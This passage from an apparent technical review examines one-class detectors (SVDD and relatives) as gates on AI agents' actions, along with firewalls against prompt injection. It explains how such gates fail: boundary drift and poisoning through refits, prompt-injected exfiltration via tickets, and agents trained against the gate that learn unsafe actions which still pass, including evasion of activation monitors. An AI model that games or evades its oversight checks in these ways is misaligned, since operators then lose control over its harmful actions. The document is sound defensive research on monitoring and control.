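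A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function can change. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states the same rule for classifiers in general, that the radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, improve on this rule by using only the fastest change near the point. Around (1.9, 1.9), the score changes by at most about 0.25 per unit, compared with 0.43 for the general limit. The radius therefore rises to 0.69, and the true distance to the boundary is 0.72. For small neural networks, Hein and Andriushchenko found local limits up to eight times lower than the general ones.

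For very distant actions, the general formula gives too small a radius. The score can't fall below zero, so the margin is never more than 0.520 and the radius never more than 1.21. But this gate rejects every action more than 1.62 from all its support vectors. The schedule (10, 10) is 12.8 from the nearest one, so it would have to move at least 11.2 to be accepted. An operator can calculate both radii and use the larger.

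Known unsafe examples weaken the guarantee slightly because they have negative weights. The limit on the rate is then multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adding (1.2, 1.2) to the plant's fit as an unsafe example brings this sum to about 1.27, which cuts the radius for a given margin by about a fifth.

The radius doesn't account for mistakes already inside the boundary. If an attacker moves a point from (1.9, 1.9) to (1.39, 1.39), the gate accepts it, and it still overloads the store. The point (1.2, 1.2) is already inside the boundary, so an attacker can use it unchanged.

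### Why the radius does not carry over to text and images

The radius measures distance between the lists of numbers that SVDD receives. If a neural network produces those lists from text or images, a tiny change to the original can cause a large change in the list. Suppose the network can stretch distances by a factor of up to L. The guaranteed radius in the original input is then

m·s / (0.858 L).

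With L = 1,000, the plant's radius of 0.40 would shrink to 0.0004. The stretching factors of a network's layers multiply, so 24 layers that can each double a distance give a limit of about 17 million. The real network may stretch distances far less, but the operator can't claim a larger radius without proving a lower limit. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) trained small language models that kept such a limit throughout training, but the limit grew rapidly with depth unless training kept the weights at unit size.

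Attackers exploit this sensitivity in practice. *ROAST* (2026) cites networks for diagnosing COVID-19 that gave wrong answers with high confidence after slight changes to their inputs. SVDD doesn't reliably detect such changes either. *Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks* (2018) tested detectors on photographs of stop signs altered to fool a classifier. Kernel SVDD had an AUROC of 0.525, close to chance, and the two versions of Deep SVDD reached about 0.67.

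The formula also relies on arbitrarily small changes to the input, which text doesn't allow. A delete command either has an extra space or doesn't, with no intermediate versions over which the score could change gradually. A guarantee about text would require checking each edit on a list of permitted edits.

### Refitting the gate to its own decisions

An operator has to refit the gate when the agent's work changes. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* lists limited adaptability to changing data among the unsolved problems of SVDD. The easiest source of new examples is the gate's record of accepted actions, but accepting an action is no evidence that it was safe.

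The boundary can then move outward gradually, even without an attacker. Suppose the plant has a single output, the recorded examples run from 0 to 1, and the operator has set the threshold 5% above the radius to reduce false rejections. The sphere has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, so the gate accepts outputs up to 1.025. The agent pursues profit by proposing 1.025. The operator adds it to the examples and refits, and the gate now accepts outputs up to about 1.051. If this repeats, each round raises the limit by 2.5%, and the limit roughly doubles after 28 rounds.

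Retraining on accepted actions doesn't move the boundary if the threshold is exactly the radius, the operator keeps all the old examples, and C is high enough to hold every example inside. The accepted actions were already inside the smallest sphere around the old examples, so adding them can't enlarge it. The gate is then stable, but it learns nothing from these actions, and only rejected actions that someone has found to be safe can extend it.

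An attacker can push the boundary in a chosen direction, which is called poisoning. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how far an attacker can push it for a simpler detector related to SVDD. This detector uses the average of n examples as its centre and accepts anything within a fixed radius. Every accepted point becomes an example and shifts the centre. They assume the worst case, an attacker who knows the detector fully, and measure the centre's shift D, in radii, after i harmful points.

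If the detector keeps every example, each new point moves the centre less than the one before, and the shift D is at most ln(1 + i/n). If it keeps only n examples and updates the average at a constant rate, each point can move the centre by 1/n of a radius, so D can reach i/n. The table shows the minimum number of harmful points for n = 1,000.

| Shift of the centre, in radii | Constant-rate update | Full memory |
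|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 649 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,086 |

Full memory is much safer against large shifts but makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes. Replacing the old example most similar to the new one, a possible compromise, was even less secure than the constant-rate update in simulations with many dimensions.

### Limiting the attacker's share

The results are more encouraging if the attacker supplies only a share ν of the new points. Ordinary points pull the centre back towards its original position, and the pull gets stronger as the centre moves away. The two effects balance when

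D = ν / (1 − ν),

and the expected shift never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. With a share of 5%, the limit is 0.053 radii, and with 20% it is 0.25. An attack that needs a larger shift will therefore fail on average. (One sentence in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round.)

The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting all ordinary points. In reality, moving the sphere leaves some of them outside, which weakens the pull. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that the system returns to a safe earlier state if the share of ordinary points it rejects exceeds α. The limit becomes

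(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)),

which is 0.058 radii for ν = 5% and α = 0.5%.

A test of the analysis used ten days of web requests to a research institute and 20 known kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks needed shifts of only 0.06 to 0.18 radii to get inside the sphere. The formula predicted that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the new data, depending on the attack. In simulations, the hardest attack succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of the new data and failed at 14%, while the easiest succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%.

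A gate that learns from one agent's accepted actions is more vulnerable than a busy web server, because that agent supplies all the new examples. ν is then 100%, and the formula gives no limit. The operator can restore a limit by drawing at least 95% of the examples in every refit from independently reviewed ones.

The numbers don't transfer directly to SVDD. Kloft and Laskov's detector weights every example equally, whereas SVDD gives most of the weight to a few outlying ones. With 5,000 examples and C = 0.02, one example can have 100 times the average weight, so a single bad example could move the centre much further than in their detector. Kloft and Laskov also held the radius fixed, because updating it would give attackers a second target, but an ordinary SVDD refit changes the radius. Their analysis extends to kernels, although the result with the rejection limit assumes a symmetry that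 Gaussian kernels may violate.

### An agent that learns what the gate accepts

So far, the agent's proposals have not depended on the gate. If training penalises rejections, the agent learns to propose whatever passes.

For the plant with s = 2, the gate accepts an area of about 3.2, of which 1.2 is unsafe. An agent that picked accepted schedules at random would overload the store nearly two times in five. At the same heat prices as before (3 per unit, then 2), the most profitable accepted schedule is about (1.81, 0.88), which earns 7.19, while the most profitable safe schedule, (2, 0), earns 6. An agent fully trained to maximise profit would therefore choose the unsafe schedule every time, with a total of 2.69 in a store that holds 2.

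A false-acceptance rate measured on other actions can't predict how often the gate will accept unsafe actions from an agent trained against it. Training searches for the most rewarding action, so even a tiny unsafe area inside the boundary is enough to defeat the gate if it contains that action. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that language models trained against monitors of their internal activity learned to evade some monitor designs but not others.

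An operator can produce the same effect without training the agent on the gate. If the operator tries ten versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the one with the fewest rejections, that version may be the most careful or the one whose unsafe actions look most ordinary. Retries also let an agent search for actions the gate will accept, especially if each rejection comes with a score that shows whether the last change helped.

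The learned region and the number of attempts allowed limit the agent's search. The operator can reduce the pressure on the gate by leaving its decisions out of the reward and returning only a rejection, without the score. If training has to include the gate, the reward should depend on a separate measurement of the action's effect, such as a gauge on the store, so that the agent gains nothing by finding an unsafe schedule that passes.

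### Defences

The gate's support vectors, weights, threshold and encoder should all stay fixed between updates. A change of encoder is easy to miss because a supplier may replace an embedding model without changing its name. The new embeddings are not comparable with the stored support vectors, so the distances the gate computes are meaningless. The operator can detect this by embedding the same hundred texts each day and comparing the results with saved copies.

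Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and checking how many ordinary points the updated detector would reject before using it. In their web tests, 0.5% was a workable limit on these rejections. This check catches a sphere that moves away from its old examples, but it would miss the gradual growth of the plant gate, which kept all its old examples inside. The operator should therefore also test each new version on a fixed set of known unsafe actions and have someone inspect a sample of the actions that only the new version accepts. The operator should compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor, because each of 28 increases of 2.5% can look harmless on its own.

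**Hard rules are worth using alongside the gate.** A fixed limit on the raw payment amount catches the extra zero that the encoder lost. An agent trained against the gate can't get past this limit by making a large payment look ordinary, but it may still find a harmful action that the limit doesn't cover.

**The operator should test for drift in both directions.** A gate calibrated to reject 1% of safe actions should reject about 10 in 1,000. Thirty rejections would be hard to explain by chance and would suggest that the agent's work has changed. A fall in rejections can also be a warning, because it may mean that the agent has learned where the boundary is. Its actions would then tend to collect just inside the boundary, as the most profitable accepted schedule does. Only about 1% of safe actions should have conformal p-values, the ones used for calibration, between 0.01 and 0.02. If 10%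 do, someone should review those actions.

None of these score checks reveals the stolen bank account, because payments to it are the same as before. To find such a change, the operator has to check the real effects of a random sample of accepted actions. If 5% of accepted actions have become harmful, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful action.

Tests can also become less useful over time. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* warns that developers may tune detectors to a published set of anomalies, and recommends testing on whole families of anomalies not used in development. For example, developers could tune the payment gate on wrong amounts and test it on wrong recipients. The paper also notes that people learn to ignore alerts after false alarms, so they may ignore a drift test that raises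 an alarm every week, even when the alarm matters.

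## How well benign-only gates work on language-model agents

Researchers have tested SVDD's closest relatives, one-class support vector machines and Deep SVDD, on language models, but not as gates. They fitted them to models' responses, to the steps of agents working in a team and to agents' plans, then measured how well the scores separated good examples from bad ones. One firewall for tool calls learns only from harmless behaviour and blocks calls that don't fit it before they run, but it relies mainly on a map of permitted tool sequences. No published test appears to place an SVDD boundary between a language-model agent and its tools, so nobody knows how such an agent would react when the boundary rejects its calls.

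### Telling safe responses from unsafe ones

The largest test evaluated models' written responses rather than their actions. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) collected about 206,000 safe examples for each of six language models and fitted several one-class methods to 80% of those examples. Each example is a list of 1,536 to 4,096 numbers representing the model's internal activations at the end of its response. The safe examples include answers to maths, programming and general-knowledge questions, harmless items from safety benchmarks, and refusals of harmful requests. The test also used about 314,000 unsafe examples per model, drawn from requests for harmful content, hateful language, and attacks that try to trick a model into breaking its rules.

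The one-class support vector machine used a Gaussian kernel on all six models, so SVDD with matching settings would learn the same boundary. The table compares the one-class machine with Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map safe examples close to one point, and with a simple classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples. "Caught" is the share of unsafe responses that a method rejects at a threshold that rejects 5% of safe ones.

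| Model | One-class machine: AUROC | Caught | Deep SVDD: AUROC | Caught | Labelled classifier: AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 21.7% | 0.507 | 6.3% | 0.982 | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.829 | 69.4% | 0.389 | 2.2% | 0.993 | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.841 | 18.5% | 0.475 | 3.6% | 0.972 | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.885 | 25.2% | 0.389 | 3.8% | 0.993 | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.850 | 56.7% | 0.535 | 7.8% | 0.990 | 94.8% |
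| Gemma 4 26B | 0.886 | 51.2% | 0.665 | 11.6% | 0.983 | 94.2% |

A gate has to work at one threshold, and a respectable AUROC doesn't guarantee that it will. On Llama 3, the one-class machine with an AUROC of 0.841 missed more than four-fifths of the unsafe responses. A false-rejection rate of 5% is also high for an agent. If that rate applied to each action and the errors were independent, the gate would interrupt 92% of harmless 50-action tasks.

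The kernel widths may explain some of the variation between models. Chen and colleagues standardised the activations, so the average squared distance between two safe examples is about twice the number of activations. At the widths they selected, two examples that far apart have a similarity of 0.56 for GPT-oss and 0.0003 for Ministral, but less than 10⁻¹³ for the other four models. With a kernel that narrow, only the safe examples closest to a new response affect its score. The one-class machine caught the most unsafe responses on Ministral and GPT-oss, which had the widest kernels, but it did almost as well on Gemma with a narrow one.

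These widths, and the settings of the other methods, were chosen to maximize AUROC. Computing an AUROC requires unsafe examples, so an operator with only feasible examples could not choose settings this way and would probably get worse results. The widths with the best AUROC may also not be the best at a 5% false-rejection rate.

Deep SVDD did worse than chance on three of the models, meaning unsafe responses tended to land closer to its centre than safe ones. An operator without unsafe examples couldn't fix this by reversing the score, because they couldn't tell that it was backwards. Deep SVDD's AUROC also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18 on Llama 3.

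Chen and colleagues designed two methods that did better than the one-class machine on nearly every model. Both start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as 16,384 features, most of which are zero for any one response. The simpler method groups the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and keeps only the 25 to 400 most often active features. It scores a response by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre in those features. Its AUROC ranged from 0.762 to 0.937, and it caught between 26% and 68% of unsafe responses at the 5% threshold.

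But an old and much simpler method, which describes the safe activations with a mixture of bell curves, did about as well. On the five larger models, its average AUROC was 0.903, against 0.904 for the frequency mask. The mixture is therefore worth including as a baseline when trying one-class detection on activations. Both methods need access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

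### Harmless topics that the examples leave out

The safe responses in the main test came from the same sources as the training examples. Chen and colleagues then added about 54,000 harmless examples from two new sources, one of everyday situations to complete and one of conversations with a helpful assistant. The frequency mask's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. At the threshold that rejected 5% of familiar safe responses, it rejected between 12% and 92% of the new harmless examples.

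For most models, the score therefore detected new topics better than it detected unsafe responses. The paper doesn't report this test for the one-class machine or Deep SVDD. SVDD could have the same problem, since it also scores a response by its similarity to the examples.

The test also shows how much a detection rate depends on the mix of unsafe examples. At the same 5% threshold, the frequency mask caught less than 1% of the unsafe responses from three models, compared with 26% to 43% in the main test. This is probably because the main test weighted the three unsafe categories equally, while this one pooled all the unsafe responses, so the larger categories counted for more.

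A small set of labels repaired most of the damage. Chen and colleagues labelled 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, and used them to rescale the scores separately in each cluster. If a response in cluster c has the score s, its new score is

g = a_c s + b_c.

Logistic regression fits a_c and b_c to the labelled examples in each cluster. If a cluster has few labels, its values stay close to those fitted to all the labelled examples. The rescaling has to differ between clusters, because stretching and shifting every score by the same amount would not change their order.

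After this calibration, the frequency mask's AUROC was between 0.962 and 0.986. It caught 68% to 98% of the unsafe responses and rejected at most 4.1% of the new harmless ones. The classifier trained on labels from the start had an AUROC of 0.953 to 0.981 in the same test, so calibration closed the gap between the two.

One per cent is still about 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 harmless ones. With only around ten labelled unsafe examples, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89, well above the uncalibrated figures. The labelled harmless examples came from the same two sources as the new test examples, so the operator would probably need new labels if the agent's users moved on to a third kind of topic.

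An SVDD gate could also reject safe actions far more often in some kinds of task than in others. On Llama 3, Chen and colleagues looked at the 98 clusters with at least ten safe responses. The single threshold that rejected 5% of safe responses overall rejected none in 71 of these clusters, but more than half in seven others. An operator with a similar gate might see an acceptable average false rejection rate while a few kinds of work had become almost impossible. Measuring false rejections separately for each kind of task would expose this problem, and separate thresholds could reduce it.

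Chen and colleagues warn that an operator may respond to such false alarms by loosening the threshold. They don't recommend replacing classifiers trained on labeled data with one-class methods.

### Finding mistakes in an agent's steps

A test on agents gave weaker results. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) had teams of language-model agents solve simulated escape rooms. One agent found the real clue among fakes, another solved the problem written on it, and a third used the answer to adjust an instrument. In the hardest rooms, a planner also chose the order of the puzzles. A program labeled every action by checking it against the known right result for that step, so no human reviewers were needed. The test data contained 17,180 actions from five language models, and about a fifth of the actions were wrong.

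The one-class methods were trained only on correct actions. Each action was described by an embedding of the agents' outputs so far, combined with measurements such as response time and length. The table shows some of the 25 methods compared.

| Method | Labelled mistakes in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | None | 0.600 |
| Deep SVDD | None | 0.592 |
| Best one-class method (a graph autoencoder) | None | 0.702 |
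| Deep SAD, an extension of Deep SVDD | 5% | 0.803 |
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | All | 0.878 |

Ma and colleagues used standard software with its default settings, including a Gaussian kernel for the one-class machine. Better settings might have raised SVDD's score above 0.600 on these data. Comparing Deep SVDD with Deep SAD is more useful, because Deep SAD also pushes known mistakes away from the centre. Adding labels for 5% of the mistakes, roughly 135 actions, raised the AUROC by about 0.21.

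These mistakes are harmless puzzle errors, such as a wrong sum or the choice of a fake clue, but like some harmful actions, they look plausible on their own. An agent that sets a thermometer to 47 instead of 74 produces a message much like a correct one. The planner's mistakes, such as ordering the puzzles so that the room can't be finished, were the hardest to detect. The average AUROC for these across all methods was 0.51, barely above chance. A gate would have the same difficulty with actions that look ordinary but leave the agent no safe way to proceed.

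### What the gate reads and how to split the test data

An operator may want to keep the contents of tool calls private and give the gate only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its reply. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much this weakens detection. The main data set has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. The detectors were trained on labelled sessions and judged each session after it had ended, so they are not gates, but their results show which inputs are useful for detecting attacks.

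A neural network had an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata alone, and the same type of network reached 0.917 with embeddings of the messages to and from the tools. An attacker who replaces one file path with another leaves the tool's name unchanged, so only the content can reveal the attack. The choice of model mattered less than the content, and XGBoost did best with an AUROC of 0.975.

A gate has to decide before the tool replies, so it has less information than these detectors had. In one split of the data, the network caught 87% of attacks that changed both the request and the reply, 82% of those that changed only the reply, and 37% of those that changed only the request. The 37% figure comes from only 57 sessions, but those attacks are the closest to what a gate would face when it checks a single call.

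Zavrak also found that splitting the data at random, the usual method, can make a detector look much better than it is. A random split puts sessions from the same task into both the training and test sets, so the detector can learn which tools go with which task instead of what an attack looks like. The table compares random splits with splits that keep each task entirely in one set.

| Input | AUROC, random split | AUROC, separate tasks |
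|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Message content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

If the agent will meet new tasks, the operator of an SVDD gate should therefore hold out whole tasks as well as whole runs. The same caution applies to the escape-room results, because Ma and colleagues split individual actions at random. Each action's description included the earlier outputs in its run, so closely related descriptions could end up on both sides of the split.

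Even using separate tasks doesn't remove every shortcut available to the detector. All the attacks in the main data set targeted one language model, while the normal sessions came from eight, and Zavrak acknowledges that the detector may partly recognise that model's writing style. On another data set, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was only 0.784.

### Learning which tool calls follow which

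*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes a working firewall that gates an agent's actions using records of harmless behaviour. Suppose a customer-service agent normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. A malicious ticket contains an instruction to email its contents to an outside address straight away. A check of that call alone may pass it, because the agent is allowed to use email and the address is valid. The firewall blocks the call because no recorded run goes directly from reading a ticket to sending an email.

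To build the firewall, the operator collects runs that contain no attacks. A program turns them into an automaton, a map of states and the permitted moves between them. Each state consists of a tool and up to three tools used before it. By default, the program discards states that occur fewer than three times in these runs, so the firewall may block a safe but very rare sequence. While the agent works, the firewall checks each proposed call against the map and blocks any call without a permitted move.

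The firewall also checks what the agent sends to each tool. It accepts numbers only within a range slightly wider than the recorded one. For text, it computes the centre of the recorded embeddings and rejects any text whose embedding lies outside a certain radius. This sphere around feasible examples is the closest thing to an SVDD gate in these studies, although it doesn't use a kernel or SVDD's weights.

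Dang tested the two checks together on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, made by splicing tool calls into new sequences. The map of sequences stopped all but 14, and the text check stopped those. With only 14 trials, the text check's true failure rate could still be as high as 23%. In another test, attackers who replaced words with synonyms got past outdated text limits 18% of the time. Dang concludes that sensitive values need an exact list of what the agent may send. For a recipient's address, a list is clearly better than a sphere, because an attacker's address can be very close to a legitimate one.

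*TraceAegis*, by Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), looks for the same kinds of problem in finished runs. It arranges tools in levels by the order in which normal runs use them, then breaks each run into short sequences. A language model summarises when each sequence is appropriate, for example that knee or arm pain should lead to a referral to orthopaedics. The system flags a run if it contains a new sequence or breaks one of these conditions.

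Liu and colleagues built two test agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests, and generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Results depended heavily on the language model behind the system. On the hospital agent, the system missed 4% of abnormal runs with DeepSeek-V3 and 7% with Gemma 3. The published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 3% of normal runs with DeepSeek but 36% with Gemma. In a company's internal attack exercise, it found 132 of 140 runs with a manipulated sequence, but judging that result would require a figure for false alarms.

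A third system, *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026), checks whether a plan suits its task. Advani trained a small neural network on 5,752 normal plans to place each plan near its own task and away from other tasks, and to reconstruct the plan's steps from a short summary. A plan looks suspicious if it is far from its task or hard to reconstruct. To make abnormal plans for testing, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal ones. Advani also used similar artificial plans to set the threshold, so the system did not rely on normal plans alone.

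The table lists the main results. They come from different tests, so a lower error rate doesn't show that one system is better than another.

| System | Errors on attacks or abnormal runs | Errors on normal runs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang's firewall, three fixed workflows | 2.2% of attacks succeed | 2.0% of tasks fail (normal workloads) | 2.2 milliseconds per call |
| *TraceAegis*, both agents, five language models | 3% to 29% missed | about 1% to 36% flagged | Checks finished runs |
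| *Trajectory Guard*, artificial errors | 9% missed | about 5% flagged | 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor |

Across all five of Dang's scenarios, 5.6% of attacks succeeded. If both that figure and the 2.2% are simple averages, about 11% succeeded in the two less structured scenarios. Dang intends the firewall for agents with a narrow task and few tools, and expects it to block more legitimate work when an agent's tasks are open-ended. An attack can fail because the agent ignores it, so the firewall may accept a larger share of harmful calls than these success rates suggest.

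The learned checks are clearly faster than using a language model as a judge. Advani measured 557 to 735 milliseconds for each language-model judgement made over the internet.

*Trajectory Guard* also flagged 86% of the attacks in the data set that Zavrak later used. But the network had not been trained on any of that data set, so it may have flagged the attacks because the whole data set was unfamiliar, as the frequency mask did with new harmless topics. Advani could have checked this by testing the network on the 605 normal sessions in the same data set, but tested none of them.

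The paper also reports a discouraging result for SVDD. Advani averaged the embeddings of each plan's steps and gave the average to a one-class support vector machine. The machine caught 71% of the abnormal plans, but only 45% of the plans it flagged were abnormal. That is about the same share as in the whole test, so flagging plans at random would have done equally well. Averaging hides a single bad step among many good ones. A gate that scores each action separately avoids this problem, but not the others.

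### What labelled unsafe actions add

The labelled classifiers did better in both direct comparisons, with an AUROC of at least 0.97 against at most 0.89 on responses, and 0.88 against 0.60 on agents' steps. This is partly because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics that *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies to gates. For a fixed rate of missed violations, no other rule or combination of rules using the same information can have fewer false rejections than a gate that compares how likely an action is among violations with how likely it is among permitted actions.

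An example shows what a gate loses if it knows only the safe actions. Suppose an agent sends three kinds of email:

| Kind of email | Share of safe emails | Share of unsafe emails |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to customers | 90% | 20% |
| Forwards to outside addresses | 6% | 80% |
| Internal newsletters | 4% | 0% |

The operator will accept a false-rejection rate of 6%. If a gate starts by rejecting the rarest kinds of safe email, it blocks all the newsletters, which uses up 4 of the 6 percentage points and catches no unsafe emails. It can then block only a third of the forwards, so it catches 27% of the unsafe emails. A gate that uses both columns blocks every forward and catches 80%. SVDD with a Gaussian kernel behaves roughly like the first gate, because it leaves out the regions where safe examples are rare.

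The labelled classifier's advantage depends on having labels for the kinds of harm the agent will cause. Chen and colleagues argue that new attacks keep appearing, and that a detector fitted only to safe data is not biased towards the old ones. That is a good reason to keep a one-class check, but the comparison of AUROCs doesn't test their argument. Testing it would require training the classifier on some kinds of attack and evaluating both methods on others.

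Labels also take work to produce. In Zavrak's main data set, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.80 with labels for a tenth of the training sessions and 0.94 with labels for all of them. Training the network on normal sessions before training it on the labels did not help. Even with labels, a classifier can do poorly on subtle attacks. On the harder data set, the best classifier caught 61% of the attacks and flagged 21% of normal sessions.

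No benign-only method covered here has shown that it can catch most of an open-ended agent's unsafe actions with a false-rejection rate as low as the Claude Code classifier's 0.4%.

All these figures come from tests that treat the agent's proposals as fixed. Ray shows that when blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, tests on recorded actions may not reveal the gate's true error rates, so the operator also has to run the agent with the gate in place.

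### What written rules can enforce

A written rule needs no examples, and if the gate can check it exactly, it has no error rate to estimate. Ray works out which rules qualify, using an assistant that sends email and transfers money. Three of its rules are:

- Never send personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- Never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day.
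- Send nothing after the user withdraws permission.

A gate can enforce the transfer limit by keeping a running total for each recipient and day, and it can enforce the withdrawal of permission by recording that permission was withdrawn. With a daily limit of $2,000, this gate would have stopped the forty $400 payments to one supplier at the sixth. SVDD could receive the same running total, but it would have to infer the limit from past payments and might set it too high or too low.

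The rule about personal data is harder to enforce. A program can check the approved list exactly, but any judgement about whether the message contains personal data can be wrong. A labelled classifier is useful for making that judgement. SVDD is a poor substitute because an email with personal data can closely resemble the agent's usual emails.

Some reasonable rules can't be enforced by any gate of this kind. Ray gives the example that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has no way to determine whether the confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, it can't reverse it, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have complied. More generally, a gate can enforce a rule without blocking compliant behaviour only if every violation becomes definite at a particular action and the gate has the information to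 recognise that action. The operator can often rewrite the rule to meet this condition, for instance by requiring the confirmation before the payment.

A list of prohibitions can still miss actions that nobody foresaw, as happened with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A list of permissions would have been safer, because it blocks everything it doesn't mention. SVDD is meant to learn the same kind of limit from examples, but a handwritten list is easier to inspect and correct when the agent is choosing among a few tools, websites or recipients. SVDD is more useful when the safe actions are combinations of numbers that nobody can list.

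### Choosing a gate for the task

The operator can combine these checks, and the right combination depends on how completely the feasible examples cover the agent's work. In the table, "SVDD's role" is a judgement based on the tests so far, since none of them used SVDD to gate a language-model agent.

| Agent | Main gate | SVDD's role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow numerical control, such as scheduling a heating plant | Fixed limits on each quantity, and a simulator if it is fast enough to check every action | Check combinations of values and states that no written rule covers | Simulations of power plants and vehicle platoons used SVDD itself, with mixed results near the boundary |
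| Fixed workflow, such as answering support tickets | A map of permitted tool sequences, exact lists of recipients and accounts, and running totals | Check numerical values within a permitted step | In Dang's test, 2.2% of attacks succeeded in fixed workflows |
| Open-ended work, such as browsing or programming | Written permissions, a classifier trained on labelled unsafe actions, and human approval for serious actions that cannot be undone | Flag unusual actions for later review, without blocking them | At 5% false rejections, the one-class machine in Chen and colleagues' test missed 31% to 82% of unsafe responses |
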